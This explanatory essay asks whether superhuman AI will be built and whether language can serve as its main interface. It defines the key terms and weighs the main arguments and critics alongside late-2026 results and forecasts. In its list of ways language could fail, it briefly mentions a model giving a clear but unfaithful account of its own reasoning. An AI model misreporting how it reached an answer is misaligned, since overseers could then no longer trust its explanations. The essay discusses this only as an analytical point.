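# Will superhuman AI be built, and can language be its main interface?

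## What do "superhuman", "inevitable" and "interface" mean here?

Superhuman AI here means AI that matches people at virtually all mental tasks and clearly surpasses them at some. Many people in and around the AI industry think it is inevitable. Some of them also think that English, or any other language people speak, will be too narrow a channel for interacting with it. Both claims are hard to assess until their main terms are defined, because people use "superhuman" in at least four senses and "inevitable" in about as many.

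### Superhuman AI and superintelligence

The definition above comes from *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. There, a set of AI systems counts as superhuman if "together" they reach human level on virtually all tasks and go substantially beyond it on some. No single system has to do everything, so one might diagnose diseases while another drafts contracts. AI Impacts also notes that no one brain can match every other brain at every task, so it compares AI with the whole human population, which includes people who are good at each task.

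In two large surveys of AI experts, researchers defined "human level" as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers (AI Impacts, 2014). They told the experts to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone had put them to work. Because the definition includes cost, a system that could do a person's job for ten billion dollars a year would not qualify.

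The step from human-level to superhuman AI is short, almost by definition. Machines have uneven talents, so a machine at least as good as people at every skill would be far better than people at many of them. AI Impacts therefore expects the first human-level system to be superhuman already. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the same prediction for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), defined there as a system at roughly the level of the median person, on the grounds that current models already exceed people in many respects but lack generality.

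Superintelligence is a more demanding standard than superhuman AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most capable people in nearly all fields, from creative work in science to good judgement and dealing with others. A group of AI systems that could prove theorems beyond any mathematician but negotiated only about as well as a good diplomat could count as superhuman AI, but it would not be a superintelligence. Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community. They do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A loose collection of specialised AI systems might fail Bostrom's test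 for the same reason and still pass the one that AI Impacts uses.

A program can be superhuman at a single task without being superhuman in the general sense. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, treats Deep Blue as an early case of superhuman performance at one task, and notes that computers have outperformed people for much longer in narrower domains such as arithmetic. The gap in chess is now very large. Stockfish, a free chess program, has an estimated rating of about 3650, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The two ratings come from separate pools of players, so the comparison is rough, but under the rating formula a gap of that size would give the stronger side about 99 points in every 100 games. Stockfish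 can only play chess, however, so a higher rating would not bring it closer to general superhuman AI.

The official American usage, which dates from 29 September 2026, has little to do with any of these. President Donald Trump signed an executive order that day, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Trump had complained a week earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. For now the new term keeps the old legal definition of AI, which Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) gives as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.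 That definition seems to cover spam filters as well as Stockfish.

The order changes no statute and puts no obligation on private parties, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress can enact one, and the order leaves open whether the proposal will be public. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory, but neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details (The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term*, 2026).

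ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were introducing a bill to ban "artificial superintelligence" on 23 September. Within a week the White House was using almost the same term, "super intelligence", for the software behind America.gov, a new website where people can ask about government services. Readers who see "super intelligence" in an American document from late 2026 have to check which of the two it means.

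### Four claims behind "inevitable"

People who call superhuman AI inevitable may have any of four claims in mind. In rising order of strength:

1. It is physically possible. No law of nature rules it out.
2. People could make it. Some route leads from what engineers can do to a working system.
3. People probably will make it.
4. People will make it whatever they decide.

An argument for one of these claims does not establish the next. AI Impacts argues for the first three in separate steps, and illustrates the gap between the first and second with the exact arrangement of water in Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes. That arrangement is physically possible, since it just occurred, but people may never be able to reproduce it on purpose. AI Impacts doubts that intelligence is like this, but showing so takes a further argument. The third claim also depends on motives, because people leave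 many possible things unmade. AI Impacts expects superhuman AI to be built because it would earn its makers money, but calls this step "relatively uncertain" because social or legal consequences could cancel the incentive. It concludes that superhuman AI seems likely, and does not make the fourth claim.

Only the fourth claim is strictly about inevitability, but the third is easily confused with it because a very high probability sounds much like inevitability. Suppose there is a 95% chance that governments permit superhuman AI, in which case it certainly arrives, and a 5% chance that they ban it and the ban holds. The third claim is then true, because the probability of arrival is 95%. The fourth is false, because governments could prevent it with a ban. In symbols, with *A* for the arrival of superhuman AI, the third claim is that P(*A*) is high, and the fourth is that P(*A* | *d*) is close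 to 1 for every decision *d* that people could take, including unlikely ones.

"People" in the fourth claim has to mean people acting together. If only one company stopped work, superhuman AI might still arrive at about the same time, because the company's rivals would continue. The outcome would then be inevitable for that company, but all the companies together, or their governments, might still be able to prevent it.

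The word also needs a date. Borretti (2026), writing about superintelligence in *On Inevitability*, points out that without one it covers the entire future of humanity, and over so long a time almost anything will happen, including human extinction. This lets a speaker move from a plausible claim about the next million years to a conclusion about what to build today, which does not follow. Borretti proposes writing "n-inevitable", where *n* is a number of years. Superintelligence is 10-inevitable if it will exist within ten years whatever anyone does. A treaty that delayed it by thirty years would refute that claim, but not the claim that it is 100-inevitable. The second and third claims also need dates. The first does not, because what the laws of physics allow does not change over time. Borretti accepts that machines could outdo brains but rejects the fourth claim, writing that "Human action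 is not inevitable."

### What a language model is

The AI systems that people talk to today are mostly language models. A language model is a program that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In the first stage, the program repeatedly guesses what comes next in an enormous quantity of writing. After each batch of guesses, an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal settings, which may number many billions, to make the next guesses slightly better.

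When a user types a question into the finished model, the program first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) compares such a list to longitude and latitude, since a few thousand numbers can locate a token among other tokens much as two numbers locate a place on a map. The program then puts these lists through many rounds of arithmetic, which change each token's numbers based on the tokens before it. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The last round produces a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

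A language model takes in words and produces words, but in between it computes with numbers, called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, describes the company's own language model, Claude, this way and adds that activations, like brain activity, are difficult to understand. Anyone can read what a model writes, but finding out what its activations stand for is a research problem.

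Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so the chain of thought can help the model reach its answer, much as notes on paper help a person with a long sum. A model can also do some of its reasoning in its activations without writing it down, which researchers call latent reasoning.

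### Interface and bottleneck

An interface is how people tell a system what they want and learn what it has done. Stockfish has a very narrow interface that takes in a chess position and returns a move. Visitors to America.gov type their questions in plain English. English is a natural language, meaning one that people speak and write. A formal language is a notation with rules so exact that a computer can check what someone has written in it. Programming languages are formal, and so is Lean, a language for mathematics that comes with a program to check every step of a proof. When people ask whether language can be the *main* interface to superhuman AI, they mean whether natural language can carry most of the communication in both directions, though some buttons, diagrams and code could remain.

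The worry about language is usually that it will be a bottleneck, the stage of a process that limits the whole. If an AI system drafts 60 reports a day and one employee, who has to approve each of them, can read six, the office sends out six a day. It would still send out six if a faster system drafted 600, while a second reader would raise the figure to 12. But the limit depends on the rule that somebody must read every report. If the employee had to check only one in ten, reading six a day would be enough to release all 60.

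Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, applied the same idea to history and called human brain power arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation, since somebody has had to think of every invention and theory. If machines took over the thinking, another stage would become the slowest, and communication between people and machines is an obvious candidate.

According to a well-known argument that connects the two questions, AI will far surpass human intelligence, and human speech and typing carry so little information per second (their *bandwidth* is so low) that people will need a faster connection to keep up. The argument's best-known advocate is Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink develops brain implants. In Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he called the first claim "obvious".

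The two halves of the question can have different answers, but the second can affect the first. Superhuman AI might arrive and prove easy to talk to, or people might find that language is inadequate and decide not to build it. The latter possibility is another reason to consider the questions together. If people could not instruct such a system or check its work, they would have a strong reason not to build it, but that reason could affect the outcome only if the fourth claim about inevitability is false.

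Speed is also just one of the ways in which language could fail between people and a superhuman system. There are five:

- Speed. Words may carry too little information per second, in either direction.
- Precision. People may be unable to say what they want exactly enough, so that a system follows their words and misses their purpose.
- Vocabulary. The system may work with concepts that no human word covers. Someone would then have to coin a neologism, a new word for a concept that has none, and other people would have to learn it.
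- Explanation. Every word in an answer may be familiar and the reasoning still too long or too strange for any person to follow.
- Faithfulness. A system's account of how it reached an answer may be clear, convincing and wrong, because the activations that produced the answer did something else.

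## Is superhuman AI possible at all?

AI Impacts argues in seven steps that people could build superhuman AI. The first four are about what physics allows, and the last three are about what engineers could do. Several of the best-known critics accept that the brain is a physical system. They mostly dispute the fifth step, which goes from "physically possible" to "possible to make on purpose".

### The argument from human brains

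Human brains exist, so physics permits human-level intelligence. But if each brain had room for only one career's worth of knowledge, a machine that could do every career would need far more storage than a brain and might cost far more. AI Impacts answers that the fair price of a task is the labour of the person who does it, not the upkeep of the whole human race. By that measure, humanity is already a system that does every task as well as the best person can, at the cost of one person's work.

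The second step is that there is no known evidence that brains are near the limit of possible intelligence. People have reached the limit at a few tasks. They can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a machine could hardly do much better than a person at choosing lunch from a menu. But the board game Go can be played much better than people play it, and a machine can be faster or cheaper than a person even at tasks it cannot do better. AI Impacts says it has not seen a careful count of how many tasks can be done better than people do them.

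Third, machines have some built-in advantages. Evolution had to make brains that used little energy and fitted inside heads small enough for birth, and computers face neither limit. AI Impacts takes its figures from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who was summarising Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence:

- Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at about 2 billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster.
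- Nerve signals travel at some hundreds of metres a second. Light, which can carry signals between computers, travels at 300 million, about a million times faster.
- A supercomputer can be as large as a warehouse.
- Software does not tire, and people can copy and edit it far more easily than they can a brain.

The first comparison probably overstates the machines' advantage, because one firing of a neuron and one cycle of a chip are different amounts of work. But the gaps are large enough that they would remain even after a substantial correction. The fourth step is the conclusion that minds more capable than human ones are very likely physically possible.

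The fifth step has to cross the gap between something being possible and people being able to make it, which AI Impacts illustrates with Niagara Falls. No one could recreate the falls exactly as they were ten minutes ago, for two reasons. First, the phrase "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" specifies a single arrangement of water, but no one can work out from it where all the water was. AI Impacts compares this to a hash function, which scrambles any input into a code. Inputs that give a particular code may exist, but finding one from the code alone can be hopeless. Second, even with a complete list of positions, no one could place the water precisely enough, and small errors would quickly grow.

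AI Impacts thinks that neither obstacle applies to superhuman intelligence, but gives little argument for this. One plausible reason is that many different designs would work, whereas only one arrangement of water counts as the right one. Human reproduction is limited evidence that superhuman intelligence can be built, because it shows that people can make new human brains but not that they can make a different kind of mind.

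The sixth step is an independent argument for the same conclusion. AI systems could already do many human tasks in 2022, such as recognising images and writing prose, though often less well than people. It would be somewhat surprising if matching people at these tasks required methods so different that nobody could ever find them. This step is much stronger now than in 2022, because AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. The seventh step combines the fifth and sixth to conclude that superhuman AI is very likely feasible.

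### Would faster machines be smarter?

The hardware figures measure only speed and size, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that speed alone would achieve much. In an extract from the book *2062* on Scroll.in, Walsh argues that a dog with a faster brain would have the same thoughts sooner, but would still not talk, play chess or write a sonnet.

This is a good objection to the idea that fast chips alone will produce human-level ability, but it is much weaker once a machine has that ability by other means. A system that did a mathematician's work equally well but a thousand times faster would finish a year of it in under nine hours. AI Impacts counts doing a task much faster or more cheaply than people as surpassing them, so by that standard the system would be superhuman at mathematics.

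Walsh's other objections concern the "singularity", the point at which a machine could redesign itself to be more intelligent, then do so again and again. He sees no reason to assume, as believers in the singularity tend to, that this starts when machines pass human intelligence, because a machine smarter than its makers might still be unable to build one smarter than itself. He also distinguishes doing a task from getting better at learning. Deep Speech 2, a program from the Chinese company Baidu, learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people, but this did not improve its learning algorithm.

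That example is weaker now, because Deep Speech 2 could only transcribe speech, whereas language models can write software, and learning algorithms are software. Neither objection rules out superhuman AI, which could arrive through decades of ordinary human engineering without any machine redesigning itself. Walsh was arguing about speed and inevitability. He expected computers to match humans eventually, in "at least half a century" and perhaps more than a century.

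### Is intelligence a single quantity?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a broader attack in 2017, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He listed five assumptions behind the belief that superhuman AI will arrive soon, and found no evidence for any of them:

1. AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate.
2. People will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like their own.
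3. People can make human intelligence in silicon.
4. Intelligence can expand without limit.
5. Once superintelligence exists, it can solve most human problems.

Most of this rests on Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" therefore means nothing. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person can do, but it would be odd to call squirrels smarter than people for that reason.

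Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version of this idea in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. To turn it into one number, somebody would have to list the types of task and weight each one. Another list with other weights would be about as reasonable and give a different number.

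They are probably right about this, but AI Impacts' definition of superhuman AI does not require a single scale. Let *h*ᵢ be the best human score on task *i* and *a*ᵢ the best AI score. An overall ranking needs weights *w*ᵢ, which are arbitrary. But if *a*ᵢ is at least as high as *h*ᵢ on every task and higher on some, then Σ*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ is greater than Σ*w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ for any positive weights. The choice of weights matters only if people still score higher on some tasks.

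Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages over AI for as long as brains and machines have different designs. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it mixes superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. Their examples of its current weaknesses are manual dexterity and interpreting everyday visual scenes. Their view seems a real reason to doubt that AI will match people at *virtually all* tasks, though it is only a prediction. They also warn against reading too much into any one failure, since people fall for optical illusions and we don't conclude from this that people lack general intelligence.

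Kelly's second objection was that a general-purpose mind must lose to specialists, because every design involves trade-offs. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel supported him in The Intrinsic Perspective with the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which establish that an algorithm that does better on one class of problems does worse on another. But the theorems cover all possible problems, including endless meaningless ones that no one will need to solve, so Hoel relied instead on a looser principle that he also saw in evolution. He argued that no single organism could both survive heat better than deep-sea bacteria and hunt better than orcas.

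A reader of Hoel's essay replied that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems in practice. There may be a limit beyond which every gain requires a loss elsewhere, but people could be a long way from it. In a later note, Hoel conceded that single systems now do well at many tasks and said he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, but he still thinks superintelligence is impossible.

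The strong form of the trade-off objection no longer holds, since one language model can now translate, write code and prove theorems. Even if specialized systems always outperformed general ones, a collection of them could still be superhuman AI. Kelly, who was arguing against a single all-purpose entity, comes close to granting this when he observes that machines as a class beat people at every physical feat, though no single machine does.

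Kelly thinks the third assumption fails because a computer can imitate any other only with unlimited time and memory. He thinks only something very like brain tissue would think very like a person in real time. Even if this is true, it limits how human an AI would be, not how capable. Kelly himself regards thinking differently from people as AI's chief asset.

He disputes the fourth by pointing out that nothing physical is known to be infinite, and asks why people could not already be at the maximum. But superhuman AI only requires the limit to be somewhat above the human level. Hoel's reader compared intelligence to speed, since machines move much faster than people even though nothing can exceed the speed of light. In chess, at least, people are nowhere near the maximum, because Stockfish plays far better than any person.

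Kelly's objection to the fifth assumption has lasted best. He calls the assumption "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. Cells take time to grow, so an experiment on ageing takes months or years however clever the experimenter is, and physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider. Mathematics is an exception, because a proof needs no laboratory. But the objection is about what superhuman AI could achieve, and it gives no reason to think that nobody could build it. Kelly allowed that he could be wrong about all five assumptions, and put the chance of an AI singularity at "greater than zero".

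### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, went further than Kelly and offered a mathematical proof. They accept, for the sake of argument, that human thought is a form of computation, so that a program which behaves like a person can exist. What they claim to prove is that learning such a program from data is intractable.

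A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size *n*, such as *n*². If the time grows like 2ⁿ, even modest problems take too long to solve. For *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000 steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has a supply of examples. Each pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves like the people in the examples. Van Rooij and colleagues make the job as easy as they can. The data contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The standard of success is also very low. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of human-like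 ones in situation *s*, the program *A* has to satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *n* is the length of the description of a situation and ε(*n*) is a small margin. Suppose that 10 words out of 100,000 would be natural as the next word of a sentence. A random choice would be right once in 10,000 tries, and the program has to do only slightly better than that. Dr. Ingenia does not even have to succeed every time, just with a probability that is not negligible. The theorem is that no tractable method can do this.

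The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives sample strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that one of two cases holds. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If the best program beat chance, the first case would hold; otherwise, the second would. This would solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so the fast method cannot exist.

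*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this reasoning. Dr. Ingenia's method has to learn from human behaviour, but the strings in the puzzle can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. A method could be excellent at learning from human behaviour and still be useless for learning those patterns. The proof works only if the method must cope with every such pattern, and then it shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

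Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the photographs in ImageNet, a collection researchers use to train programs to recognise objects. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that learning to classify those photographs, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones, is intractable. But programs learned to classify the photographs in 2012.

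Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly follow those of grammar. A learning method can be built to favour the right kind of structure (an *inductive bias*), as the networks that first mastered ImageNet were. Guerzhoy's examples of patterns that cannot be learned include the output of cryptographic hash functions, which are closely related to AI Impacts' example of something possible that nobody can produce on demand. No one has shown that human behaviour is unlearnable in this way. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that it is easy to learn. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

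A second paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), raises a difficulty for the view that no physical process could tractably produce human-level language. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced people, so either the problem is tractable or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This counts against the idea that every way of producing a mind is intractable, but it does not bear directly on the theorem, since evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour.

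The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* gives a more general reply, pointing out that complexity theory mainly concerns fully general solutions to a problem as its size grows. For example, perfect play on chess boards of every size is provably intractable, yet Stockfish beats everyone on the ordinary board.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that the AI systems people actually build must fail even Dr. Ingenia's low standard, however impressive they look. Yet language models choose plausible next words far more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that text is only part of human behaviour and that their theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex, but the proof does not establish where the failure would occur. Even a sound proof would not rule out superhuman AI. Stockfish is superhuman at chess without playing much like a person, and other systems could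 do other jobs in ways that are just as different from ours.

### Can mathematics model a mind?

The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe have argued for years that human-level AI is impossible because nobody can write down the mathematics it would need. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) argues that human-level AI would have to be able to hold a dialogue, but that no program can reproduce human dialogue because no mathematical model can capture it. Its reasons for thinking dialogue can't be modelled include that conversation varies too much for any amount of training data to cover, and that speakers leave much of what they mean unsaid.

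In 2019, Landgrebe and Smith could point to Siri and Alexa as the state of the art. They asked for a machine that could talk about an open-ended variety of topics without special effort from the person. Chatbots, which are mathematical models, now do this well enough for ordinary use. Landgrebe and Smith can still maintain that no machine has mastered dialogue "in its full generality", but the version of the premise that anyone could test in 2019 has not held up.

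Their later work rests more on the idea of a complex system. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a machine's imitation of a mind to a weather forecast, which captures the weather only in part. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, explain the limit in terms of ergodicity. A process is *ergodic* if one history, followed for long enough, has the same averages as the whole set of possible histories. As an example of a non-ergodic process, they borrow a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. The average over all gamblers grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical gambler wins about half the time, so their wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the starting sum, while the typical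 gambler has about 0.5% of their starting sum left.

Machine learning assumes that the situations a system will meet come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is not ergodic and keeps changing, so good results on past data don't guarantee good results in the future. This is true, but it also applies to people. Doctors who meet a new disease have also learned only from the past, and they often manage without a guarantee of success.

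Landgrebe and Smith must therefore explain why brains can cope when machines cannot. They argue that a computer can only run a model, and that no one will ever obtain an adequate model of a brain. They accept that the mind is physical. But an exact simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, along with everything around the brain that affects it, and nobody could measure all that.

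Landgrebe and Smith are surely right about the measurement, but a machine can match people at some tasks without reproducing the brain. Stockfish plays chess better than Magnus Carlsen and contains no model of his brain. Kelly makes a similar point about aircraft, whose inventors were inspired by flapping wings but ended up with fixed wings and propellers. Landgrebe and Smith's argument rules out superhuman AI only if some tasks require reproducing the whole brain, and they mostly assert this without showing it.

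They also concede more than their titles suggest. They accept that neural networks are flexible enough to represent the right function, and that a brain's behaviour might be computable if someone knew its equations. But they deny that anyone could get the right model from data. Guerzhoy sorted sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke and found that a surprising number depend on what machines can learn. That is partly an empirical question, so the performance of actual systems counts as evidence.

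Landgrebe and Smith distrust that evidence, with some reason. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official answers from memory. But leaked answers cannot explain the 2026 proofs of open problems, because those problems had no known solutions.

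Mathematics is a favourable case for machines because its rules stay the same. Landgrebe and Smith's worry is stronger where circumstances keep changing, as in a large company's software. They cite Amazon's outages of March 2026 as an example of the damage AI-written code can do when it does not fit the system around it. But they also say that language models are very effective at programming if people carefully review the output. That makes this a reliability problem, which engineers may or may not solve, rather than a mathematical barrier.

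## How close is it, by present results and forecasts?

As of December 2026, AI systems do some mental tasks better than any person but fail at others that a competent professional can manage. Superhuman AI would have to match people at virtually all mental tasks, so even outstanding results in one field do not show that it is close. How close it is depends as much on AI's remaining weaknesses, and how quickly they are shrinking, as on its strengths.

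### Strengths and weaknesses in late 2026

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics. The research group Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems with known answers. The writer Benjamin Todd reports that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

AI systems have also solved problems whose answers nobody knew. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a series of such results from May to November 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a fairly well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In October it released 706 significant results together.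 On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how often prime numbers occur, was the most famous open question in mathematics.

Programming is the other clear strength. METR, a group that evaluates AI, measures it by *time horizon*, which is how long an expert would need for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. On 8 May 2026 METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This means Mythos could complete about four in five of the software tasks that take an expert three hours. Less than three weeks earlier the record had been an hour and a half. Models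 now often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, though not necessarily at an 80% success rate.

AI has nearly caught up with professionals at forecasting too. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a contest between AI programs and ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

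Language models do much worse when they have to control a body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Clumsiness matters less for superhuman AI, which only has to match people at mental tasks, but planning a movement and noticing that it has gone wrong are partly mental.

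Judging research is a purely mental task, and models are poor at it. In a test called *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better of two proposals for research on AI safety. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) that two scored near chance and one below it. Random guessing would get 46 of the 92 pairs right, give or take about five, so the test is too small to rank the models reliably. Still, the results give no sign that the models that excel at mathematics have become better judges of research.

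In an April interview, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named some more general gaps: models do not update their underlying knowledge when they encounter something new, they lose track of information over long tasks, and they still make basic logical mistakes (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026).

### Is intelligence still the missing part?

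Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks the remaining gaps have little to do with intelligence. In an essay published on X on 22 November 2026, two days after Alpöge's announcement, he identified them as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (reported in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). "Plumbing" seems to mean the infrastructure that connects a model to the data and tools it needs. Experimentation is the limit Kelly stressed in his attack on "thinkism".

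In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest questions in the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Wang says those questions demand more intellectual ability than most engineers or business people need at work, so if models could answer them but still not do the engineers' jobs, they must have lacked something other than intelligence. Developers spent the next two years supplying know-how, context and practical skills, and models became good at programming and at carrying out long tasks on their own. Wang says the Riemann hypothesis may be the most demanding problem people have ever posed, and that AI research is much easier. He concludes that models will be intelligent enough to automate AI research and improve themselves. The Free Press Journal reports that he thinks the scientific and technical problems of making models more capable are likely solved.

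The argument works only if problems lie on a single scale of difficulty, so that a system that can solve the hardest can solve all the easier ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account of AI as a "strange intelligence" gives a reason to doubt this, and the TASTE results are a direct counterexample. Choosing the better of two research proposals is surely easier for an expert than proving the Riemann hypothesis, but models do it badly. Wang could reply that taste in research is a kind of know-how, which developers will supply as they have supplied other know-how. That may be right, but if every skill that models lack counts as know-how, no failure could be evidence that they lack intelligence.

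The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson objected that proving a conjecture differs from inventing a theory. A conjecture is a precise statement that someone has already chosen, and a proof either works or does not, so a system can try millions of approaches and discard the failures. Someone inventing a theory has to decide what needs explaining and which concepts to use, and may not know for years whether the choice was good.

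Hassabis made much the same distinction at Davos in January 2026, in remarks that Marcus (2026) quotes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. He said that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one, and gave Einstein's general relativity as an example of what AGI should be able to produce. He said the systems of the time were "nowhere near" that, however many Erdős problems they solved.

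Inventing theories and finishing them overlap, however. According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. If Alpöge and Claude's proof contains such ideas, it is evidence that AI can help to invent theories as well as finish them. Mathematicians cannot tell yet, because the proof is very long and still rough. Understanding AI also raises the possibility that the skill hardly extends beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

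Wang thinks that superintelligence is arriving but that people can still change the outcome. He calls it "lazy thinking" within the AI industry to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is building it safely. TheWrap quotes him as saying that a good future probably requires the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its "default path". The Free Press Journal notes that he does not say whether Meta is on that path.

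### What forecasters expect

The detailed forecast with the shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about very rapid progress. Its first milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher". An AI company would rather have this system and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The second milestone is a "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This is more demanding than superhuman AI and not far short of superintelligence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect the first milestone in 2027 and put the chance of the second before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

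Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that large by November. Their straight-line projection of the recent pace of progress reaches the superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, and their exponential projection of the speed-ups that AI staff report reaches it in mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that fit METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027.

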